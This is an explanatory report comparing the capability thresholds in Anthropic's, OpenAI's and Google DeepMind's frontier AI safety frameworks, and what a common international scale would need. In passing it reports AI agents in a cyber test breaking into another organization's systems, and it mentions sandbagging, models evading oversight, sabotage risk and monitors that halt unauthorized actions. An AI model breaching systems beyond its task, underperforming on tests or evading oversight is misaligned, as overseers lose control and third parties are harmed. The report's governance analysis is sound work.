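# Harmonizing AI developers' capability levels into a common international scale

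## What capability levels are and what a common scale would have to fix

A capability level describes something an AI model might be able to do, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, and marks the point at which the developer should protect the model more strictly. Three leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each publish a set of these levels for their own models. The sets cover overlapping subjects but differ in wording, the number of levels and what follows when a model reaches one. A common international scale would give companies and governments a single set to work from, and might one day trigger duties under a treaty.

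The models in question are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led report with contributors from many other countries, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed limit on a model's size or the computing power used to train it.

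A developer sets out its levels in a safety framework, a published document listing the capabilities it treats as dangerous and the steps it will take when a model has them. The first frameworks came out in late 2023. By December 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of which contained capability thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability that the framework describes as calling for stronger protection. When a framework ranks several thresholds, each is a level or tier.

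Sorting capabilities this way helps developers reserve strong protections for the models that need them, which makes sense because those protections cost money and get in the way of legitimate users such as biologists. Past accidents offer little help in deciding which models those are. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, nuclear engineers can often work from records of failed components, whereas estimates for frontier AI rest largely on expert judgment. Developers can test a model's abilities before releasing it, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) accordingly describes capability levels as a proxy for risk. The proxy is imperfect because a model that can explain how to make a weapon poses a much larger risk when anybody can download it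 than when it is behind a company's filters.

Companies use these levels only for a narrow class of harms. The Frontier Model Forum gives four criteria for that class: the model adds to the danger beyond what a search engine already does, the damage would be severe and widespread, there is a credible way the model could lead to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible. Every Forum member's framework covers at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and AI systems that act or improve themselves beyond human control.

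### If a model can do X, then safeguards Y

Frameworks typically rest on a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an early full account of the idea, gives an example about biological weapons. The example involves a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no deep expertise. The condition is met if the model could advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

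The developer may therefore offer the model only in ways that prevent a determined person from extracting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. If the developer cannot do both, it should not release or keep the model.

Safeguards are the measures developers take to meet these duties, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users ask, and protecting the weights from theft. The two duties are connected, because anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training.

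The if-then form appeals partly because people can accept it while disagreeing about how near the danger is. It requires little beyond testing until a model has the dangerous ability, and protections once it does. Testers can never fully rule out that a model has the ability, so the Carnegie Endowment paper recommends a buffer, with the developer acting once tests suggest that the ability is near.

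Finding that a model has reached a capability level does not settle whether its safeguards are good enough. A developer can argue that they are in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence," that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The method dates back to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For a frontier model, "safe" means in practice that the remaining risk is acceptable, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept.

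### Uplift, baselines and elicitation

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, such as a novice's chance of building a weapon, compared with a stated baseline. It depends on the person as well as the model. The baseline is the set of tools that the tester assumes the person has anyway. If *p*₁ is the chance of success with the model and *p*₀ the chance with the baseline tools alone, uplift can be expressed as the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ or the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀.

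People use the word more loosely than that. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use it for any gain in human performance, while the UK's AI institute uses it for help given to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human.

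Researchers cannot run the ideal experiment, which would compare how often novices succeed in building a weapon with the model and with only the baseline tools, so they use harmless stand-ins. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. Working alone, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 who had AI models as well as the internet, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6 percent) who had only the internet. The AI users tended to get further through the intermediate steps, but the trial found no uplift on the main outcome.

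By contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone on biology problems they worked through at a computer. Both results can be right, since a person may know the answer and still fail in the laboratory. Neither is much evidence about the stronger models of late 2026. But if a common scale did not specify the type of test, one assessor could report a large uplift where another reported none. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. It adds that uplift varies with the user, because a lone novice, an organized group and a state laboratory start with different abilities.

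Both of those trials used the internet as the baseline. The developer of Beam, a model released in November 2026, used another AI model instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, some with Beam and some with Kimi K3, an existing model whose weights anyone can download. The sample was too small to establish much, but the choice of baseline matters because it makes the test a measure of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what other available models already pose.

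A baseline that moves in this way can drift. Suppose each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the model before it. No single release crosses a five-point threshold, but together the five raise the chance by ten points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of this kind of accumulation. Fixing the baseline at a past year prevents this drift, but it means a company must keep restricting its model even after rivals have released the same ability without safeguards.

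Assessors can also differ in elicitation, the effort they make to bring out the most a model can do by giving it better instructions, tools or more computing time. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) cite a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, where a tenfold larger computing budget improved models' performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. They observe that a threshold is more permissive than it looks if it doesn't state the computing budget.

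### Why a treaty might want shared levels

A treaty on frontier AI would attach duties to particular models, which might include declaring them or admitting inspectors to the places that hold them. These duties need a trigger that every party interprets the same way, like the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals. Without one, two governments could treat the same model differently while each believed it was complying.

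At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments announced a plan to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals due before the next summit in France (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). More than two years later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" as a research priority. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

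### Four things "harmonization" can mean

People who call for harmonized levels may be asking for any of four kinds of agreement.

| Agreement on | What the parties settle | What they leave open if they stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Which dangers to watch, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks | How capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous |
| Thresholds | The ability that marks each level | How anyone shows that a model has the ability |
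| Evidence | Tests, baseline, elicitation effort and the result that counts as reaching the threshold | What the developer or the state must then do |
| Consequences | The safeguards, declarations or inspections that follow | Which models they apply to, unless the parties share thresholds and evidence too |

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have the same threshold in their frameworks, which a model reaches if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. They jointly test a new model on a harmless laboratory exercise. Novices succeed 10 percent of the time with a search engine, 18 percent with the best free AI model and 20 percent with the new one. Alder uses the search engine as its baseline, sees that the success rate has doubled and declares the threshold reached. Birch uses the free model as its baseline, sees a gain of two percentage points and declares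 that the new model falls short. The companies reach opposite findings from the same threshold and data because they never agreed on what would count as evidence that a model had reached the threshold.

If Birch adopts Alder's baseline, both companies find that the model has reached the threshold. Alder restricts the model to vetted laboratories and tightens the security around its weights, while Birch adds a filter and sells the model to everyone. The companies now differ in what they do once a model reaches the threshold, and refining the threshold's definition further would not remove that difference.

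Something similar happened in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI put its model in a formal cyber tier and added the matching safeguards. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so the stronger result triggered nothing under it. Anthropic did limit who could use Mythos Preview, but no written threshold required it to. A treaty could not easily rely on that kind of discretion, even if a company used it well.

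Proposals differ in how much of the table they cover. Anterola and colleagues define harmonization as a common minimum plus a shared measurement procedure, which covers thresholds and evidence and lets each company be stricter. The World Internet Conference report calls for thresholds set in advance and for evaluations that yield comparable, reviewable evidence. On evidence, British government guidance quoted by Pistillo says thresholds should be specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them.

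Developers agree most on which domains to cover. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research recur most often in the frameworks that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares, though the thresholds within each domain vary by company. This agreement makes it easy to overrate a crosswalk, a table that matches the levels of one scheme to those of another. Such a table can show that two thresholds use similar words, but not that two assessors would apply those words to the same models.

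### Three positions

One position is to build the scale from the thresholds that companies already use, narrowing the differences between them. A second is for governments or standards bodies to set the levels and for companies to apply them. The third is to do without fixed levels and judge each model on its own evidence, for instance through a safety case.

Supporters of the three disagree about whether different assessors would place the same model at the same level, whether China and developers other than the three companies would accept the same thresholds, and how much a treaty text must specify in advance for states to hold one another to it.

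## How the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind schemes are built

Anthropic's "ASL-3", OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's "CCL" refer to different kinds of things. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards. High is a degree of capability, in a subject such as cybersecurity, at which a model needs safeguards. ASL-3 therefore can't be ranked above or below High. CCL, short for Critical Capability Level, is Google DeepMind's name for any described ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards, and its framework lists five.

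Each company has also changed its scheme since first publishing it, so the same label may mean different things in documents from 2023 and 2026.

### Anthropic

Anthropic released the first version of its policy in September 2023. It modelled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous germs. Each ASL likewise covered both a class of models and the safeguards for that class. Anthropic also promised that by the time it built models at one level, it would have defined the tests for the next.

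In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two meanings of "ASL". According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the term now referred only to groups of safeguards, and a new list of capability thresholds set out which abilities called for stronger safeguards. A model with one dangerous ability could therefore trigger the safeguards for that ability without moving up a class overall.

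The same revision made testing less prescriptive. The old policy specified details such as how much computing power to spend on elicitation and how wide a safety buffer to leave. The new one required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The revision also downgraded one threshold, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, to a checkpoint. Reaching it prompted more testing but did not automatically increase safeguards.

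Anthropic then made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March it added a threshold for assisting state weapons programs, split its threshold for automated AI research in two, and dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It had concluded that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." In May it removed sophisticated insiders, and all employees whom a state had recruited or coerced, from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Because the name ASL-3 stayed the same, an agreement that required "ASL-3 security" in April 2025 would have required less by June, unless its drafters had written the April requirements into the text.

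If a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic had to identify the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them. In early 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

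Two weeks later, in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It had found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, so it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about a model's risk. Version 3.4, in effect from July 8, 2026, has four capability thresholds, which cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems placed where they could sabotage important work, and AI that automates research. None covers cyberattacks. Three of the four updates between April and July 2026 changed a threshold, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize."

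For each threshold, Anthropic lists two sets of measures. Its company plan covers the measures it expects to take regardless of what its competitors do. Its industry-wide recommendations cover the measures it thinks every leading developer would have to take to keep the risk low, and Anthropic declines to commit to taking these unilaterally.

For known weapons, Anthropic's plan is nearly the same as the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it expects to satisfy the recommendation too. These include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and measures against theft of the model weights.

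For automated research, the recommendation and Anthropic's own plan differ. The recommendation calls for controls that bind even the company's chief executive and for security at roughly SL4 on a RAND scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5 according to the strength of the attacker. Anthropic's plan includes ambitious security research projects, logs of all critical AI development work, systematic checks on how its models behave, and published results with outside review, but no promise to reach SL4.

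This version of the policy keeps ASLs only as names for safeguards already in use. ASL-3 describes Anthropic's safeguards for its existing models, and the policy does not define an ASL-4 for future ones.

When Anthropic crosses a threshold, it mainly has to explain itself. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. In the report, Anthropic must discuss whether it believes it has crossed any threshold, whether it meets the matching recommendation, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Between reports, it must separately analyze any model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

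Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what happens to the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. Reviewers publish their findings but cannot block a release.

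### OpenAI

OpenAI grades capability directly. The first version of its framework (OpenAI, 2023) had four levels for each category of risk: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept only High and Critical because the company had not used the lower two in its work. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal compliance.

A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Because the levels differ partly in the kind of threat involved, a model could become much better at helping with known attacks and still be at High.

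The two levels apply only in what OpenAI calls tracked categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A danger must meet five criteria to qualify. The capability must have a plausible path to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, out of reach with older tools such as those of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

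OpenAI puts dangers that fall short of these criteria but still worry it into research categories, which have no levels. It lists five: acting alone over long periods, underperforming on tests (sandbagging), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. Nuclear weapons are included because the company cannot fully study them outside classified settings. Research categories can still affect what OpenAI does. It responds to sandbagging, for example, by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

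OpenAI's obligations for a model at High depend on the category in which it reached that level. All three tracked categories require security controls, and self-improvement requires nothing more. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. For cybersecurity, it must meet both of those requirements and also have safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale use inside the company.

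OpenAI's security controls are a list of practices, including strict access limits, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. OpenAI aligns them with general information-security standards such as ISO 27001 and does not assign them a RAND level, which makes them hard to compare with the security that Anthropic recommends or Google DeepMind sets out.

The Critical level applies earlier, requiring safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. An unreleased model could still be misused by a thief or a malicious employee, and one skilled at hacking could break out of its test environment or disable the systems that monitor it. The framework gives examples of suitable safeguards for High but none for Critical. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified what would meet a Critical standard.

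To place a model at a level, OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel considers the scores alongside other evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can then find that the model has or has not reached the level, or ask for deeper study such as laboratory trials.

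The panel then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. That person also appoints the panel and can act without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

#### The first model at Critical

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rules in August 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It began monitoring all internal use of Astra that involved tools. Previously, it had required this monitoring only for some training and testing.

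OpenAI was also dealing with a separate incident, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into another organization's systems. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It also tightened the isolation of its research systems and expanded its monitoring. It estimated that the expanded monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

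According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on August 28 and formally placed Astra at Critical on September 1. By then it had trained the model to refuse 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It had also prepared monitors that could stop a task if the model seemed to be acting without authorization. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 along with its *Safety overview* (2026), and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

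The prospect of a Critical model slowed OpenAI down, although the separate incident also contributed. The company had no published Critical standard to work from. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it instead described the new requirements in a series of announcements and left the April 2025 text in place. Outsiders could read what OpenAI had done but could not compare it with a standard written beforehand.

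OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework to connect its safeguards across training and release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats full safety cases as a goal to build towards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to outside release. These documents suggest that a revised scheme might attach more duties to stages of a model's life and fewer to its capability level. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by early December 2026.

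### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, 2026, centers on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To define a CCL, the company starts with a severe harm, identifies the main ways a model could lead to it, and then describes the smallest set of abilities the model would need.

The five CCLs concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behavior; the acceleration of AI research; and the full automation of AI research. Google DeepMind labels the manipulation level exploratory. Every CCL has "level 1" in its name, but version 3.1 contains no level 2.

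Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, or TCLs, for risks that are significant but less than severe. Of the two so far, one covers weapons attacks on a smaller scale than the weapons CCL. The other covers a model that understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no TCL, so each has one level, while weapons have two and AI research and loss of control, taken together, have three.

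OpenAI uses "tracked" for a whole category of risk, within which a model may reach High or Critical, while Google DeepMind uses it for a single threshold below a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Matching the two schemes on this word would therefore equate a category of risk with a capability threshold.

#### Alert thresholds

An alert threshold is set below a CCL to warn that a model might reach the CCL before its next full assessment. Google DeepMind needs this warning because it does not fully test every version of a model. It assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, and repeats the assessment for later versions only if they have improved enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

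The company can base an alert on test scores, expert opinion or other information. When a model triggers an alert, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If they judge that the risk is acceptable and that the model is still far from the CCL, they may move the alert threshold instead. A common scale would need to specify whether an alert counts as reaching a level, since a model can trigger one without reaching the CCL.

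To assess AI research capability, Google DeepMind can also use its own record of how much the models have helped its research. This record is useful evidence because the company doubts that anyone will try much harder than it does to speed up AI research, though outside attackers might try harder than it does to draw a dangerous weapons capability out of a model. A government inspector or a rival would find the record difficult to obtain.

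#### What a CCL or TCL triggers

A model at either kind of level needs a residual risk assessment, an estimate of the danger that remains after safeguards. At a CCL the company must add a safety case. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it must find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model externally. For AI research and loss of control, it must do so before both external release and high-risk internal use.

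These assessments do not hold up further development, which is a large difference from OpenAI's rule for Critical. Google DeepMind does consider during development whether the weights are secure enough. It recommends a security level for each CCL, based on RAND's scale:

- Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation call for level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded attackers that are not states.
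- Acceleration of AI research calls for level 3.
- Full automation of AI research calls for level 4, which Google DeepMind says the whole field must adopt.

The levels reflect the drawbacks of stronger security as well as a model's danger. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want to steal a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but it recommends only level 2+ for such a model. It reasons that automated defenses and other adaptations would limit the damage, so stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. It can also depart from a recommended level if it judges the existing security adequate.

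Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function" without naming the people or committee involved. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. If a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL) and poses an unmitigated material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with governments.

### How a competitor's conduct can change the duties

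Under all three schemes, a company's obligations can depend on what other companies have done. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in a category if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

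Google gives itself more discretion. When it estimates the risk of releasing a model, it can consider that similar models are already available with weaker safeguards. It can lower the recommended security for the same reason, or because it believes the benefits of letting anyone download the weights outweigh the risks.

Anthropic's main check is procedural. If the argument that competitors already pose similar risks plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. The company must also publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

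Anthropic has also made two commitments that apply once a model crosses its threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having such a model, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

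Under these clauses, two identical models released a year apart could reach the same level but receive different safeguards because the market had changed. Parties to a common scale would have to agree on when, if ever, a developer may reduce its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker.

### The three schemes side by side

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would respond fairly similarly to a hypothetical model that gave novices enough help with a known biological weapon to meet all three companies' thresholds. Anthropic would keep the model under ASL-3 protections and discuss the risk in a report. OpenAI would classify it as High and require security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before release. Google DeepMind would find that it had reached the weapons CCL, recommend security level 2+ and require a safety case before release.

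If the next version could also help an expert design a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones, OpenAI would move the model to Critical and have to stop development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use if the model could stand in for scarce specialists. Google DeepMind could strengthen its safeguards, but its framework has no higher weapons level.

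| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Thresholds describe a capability or use; ASLs name safeguards already in place | A degree of capability within a tracked category | A described capability in one domain |
| Steps | Four thresholds, with no overall ranking | Two in each tracked category: High and Critical | One to three per domain; five CCLs and two TCLs in all |
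| Trigger | Crossing a threshold calls for the measures in the company plan and a published account of the risk | High requires safeguards before release, and for cybersecurity before large-scale internal use; Critical requires them during development | A CCL requires a safety case before outside release, and for AI research before high-risk internal use; a TCL requires a residual risk assessment only |
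| Required security | At least ASL-3 for both weapons thresholds; roughly RAND SL4 recommended to the industry for novel weapons and automated research | OpenAI's own list of controls at High; no standard specified at Critical | Level 2+, 3 or 4 recommended for each CCL; no fixed level for TCLs |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust must also approve if competitors' risks are a major part of the argument | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

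## Where each company draws its lines, domain by domain

Two thresholds match if a model that reached one would normally reach the other. Thresholds with similar headings may not match. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological weapons, but where each threshold falls depends on who the model helps, what that person could do without it, what they do with its help, how much of the work the model does alone, and how much harm could result.

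### Chemical and biological weapons

All three companies have a threshold for models that help people of modest skill or means to make a weapon. OpenAI sets its High level at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, enough for them to create a known biological or chemical threat. Counterfactual assistance means uplift, and a novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. Anthropic describes nearly the same person, someone with perhaps an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

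The two companies differ more over what this person does with the help. OpenAI's threshold covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's covers creating or obtaining a weapon and then deploying it. A model that could help a student grow a pathogen but not spread it might therefore reach High without crossing Anthropic's threshold. A model that could only help someone steal and release a finished chemical weapon might cross Anthropic's threshold without reaching High.

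OpenAI and Anthropic also consider different scales of harm. A chemical attack that killed 5,000 people would be severe harm by OpenAI's definition, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Anthropic's threshold concerns "catastrophic damages", and the company uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, so it might well decide that the same attack fell short. The difference probably matters less for biological weapons, since a contagious agent that can kill thousands can often kill many more.

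Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources rather than their training. Its weapons CCL applies when a model gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift, in certain reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. The framework doesn't specify a medium-resourced actor's budget or describe the scenarios. An experienced microbiologist with little money seems to qualify, but OpenAI would be unlikely to call that person a novice.

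Google DeepMind's wording for the CCL could cover any added chance of a severe attack, or only added expected harm that is itself severe. Expected harm is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Expected deaths would rise from 10 a year to 30. The model has reached the CCL on the first reading, but on the second, 20 more deaths a year probably isn't enough.

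Google DeepMind's weapons CCL also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI keeps these in a research category, and Anthropic's thresholds don't include them. Google DeepMind's lower weapons level, the TCL, concerns the same actors and scenarios as the CCL but requires only a material risk of smaller attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have no threshold that low.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a further threshold for new weapons. OpenAI's Critical level applies if a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the top danger class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic's threshold concerns a program that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace that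 specialist at every stage from designing the agent to spreading it, and if the result could be at least as bad as COVID-19.

A model that made one of those specialists far more productive could thus reach Critical at OpenAI without crossing Anthropic's threshold, because it hadn't replaced anyone. A model also reaches Critical at OpenAI, even if the threat isn't novel, if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated biological threat without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic would handle a known agent under its known-weapons threshold, however little of the work a human did.

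Google DeepMind has no higher weapons level, and its existing CCL could miss a model that helped only a well-funded program.

| Threshold | Who gains | Compared with | To do what | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Create a known threat | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
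| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | No date given | Develop a new threat, or produce a regulated or new one without human intervention | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | No baseline given | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | "Catastrophic", with no figure |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A funded team without a top specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Design, produce and spread a new agent | COVID-19 or worse |
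| Google DeepMind CCL | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Carry out reference scenarios | "Severe", with no figure |
| Google DeepMind TCL | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Carry out reference scenarios | "Significant but not severe" |

### What the different baselines change

OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Google DeepMind's baseline without generative AI sound almost alike, since few people used generative AI in 2021, but they give different results when other tools improve. If a company launched a cheap, easy gene-synthesis service in 2026, novices could do more without any AI, so Google DeepMind would measure less uplift from the same model. OpenAI would still compare the novice with someone in 2021, and would in effect credit the model with some of the new service's contribution.

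Anthropic's 2023 baseline also makes its threshold harder to reach. Suppose a team of biologists has a 1 percent chance of producing a new biological agent with the tools of 2021, a 4 percent chance with the best AI models of 2023, and a 6 percent chance with a new model. The new model multiplies the chance by six relative to the 2021 baseline, but by only one and a half relative to the 2023 baseline. If assessors had agreed that a doubling was enough, the model would reach the threshold under the 2021 baseline but not under the 2023 one.

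Anthropic introduces the year 2023 with "e.g.", so the date is only an example. For known weapons, it requires a model to "significantly help" but does not specify the baseline for comparison.

None of these thresholds uses a competitor's latest model as its baseline, so they avoid the drift that a moving baseline allows.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI defines its cyber levels by technique. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do this either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning those whose owners have added protections beyond the defaults, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

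A model can reach Critical in two ways. The first is to find and exploit zero-days, flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, at all levels of severity and in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Critical differs from High mainly in requiring more autonomy, more novelty and stronger targets. Neither level specifies who the attacker is, what tools they already had, or how many people the attack would hurt.

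Google DeepMind defines its cyber CCL by outcome. A model reaches it if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A model that coached amateurs through well-known attacks on hospitals might qualify without automating anything. The same model would probably not reach OpenAI's High level, which focuses on automation and scale.

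Expected harm also depends on how well people defend themselves. If software makers began fixing flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, a model with unchanged skills might add too little expected harm to meet Google DeepMind's definition. OpenAI's levels could shift too, but only to the extent that hardened targets became harder to break.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Exceptional hacking skill alone would not trigger its misalignment or research threshold, but a model with that skill could cross the first if people relied on it for sensitive work, or the second if it could also automate research.

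### AI that speeds up AI research

Each company measures a model's help with AI research against its own staff or its own past progress. OpenAI places a model at High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This threshold describes how much help the staff get but doesn't specify how much faster the company's models improve as a result.

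Anthropic has one threshold for automated research, which can be crossed in two ways. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers for no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic defines as overall capability improving at least twice as fast as normal.

Anthropic uses two baselines for the normal rate, the pace it would have expected and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models, both without significant help from AI. The doubling counts only if automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly caused much of it, and if further acceleration seems likely should the trend continue. Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

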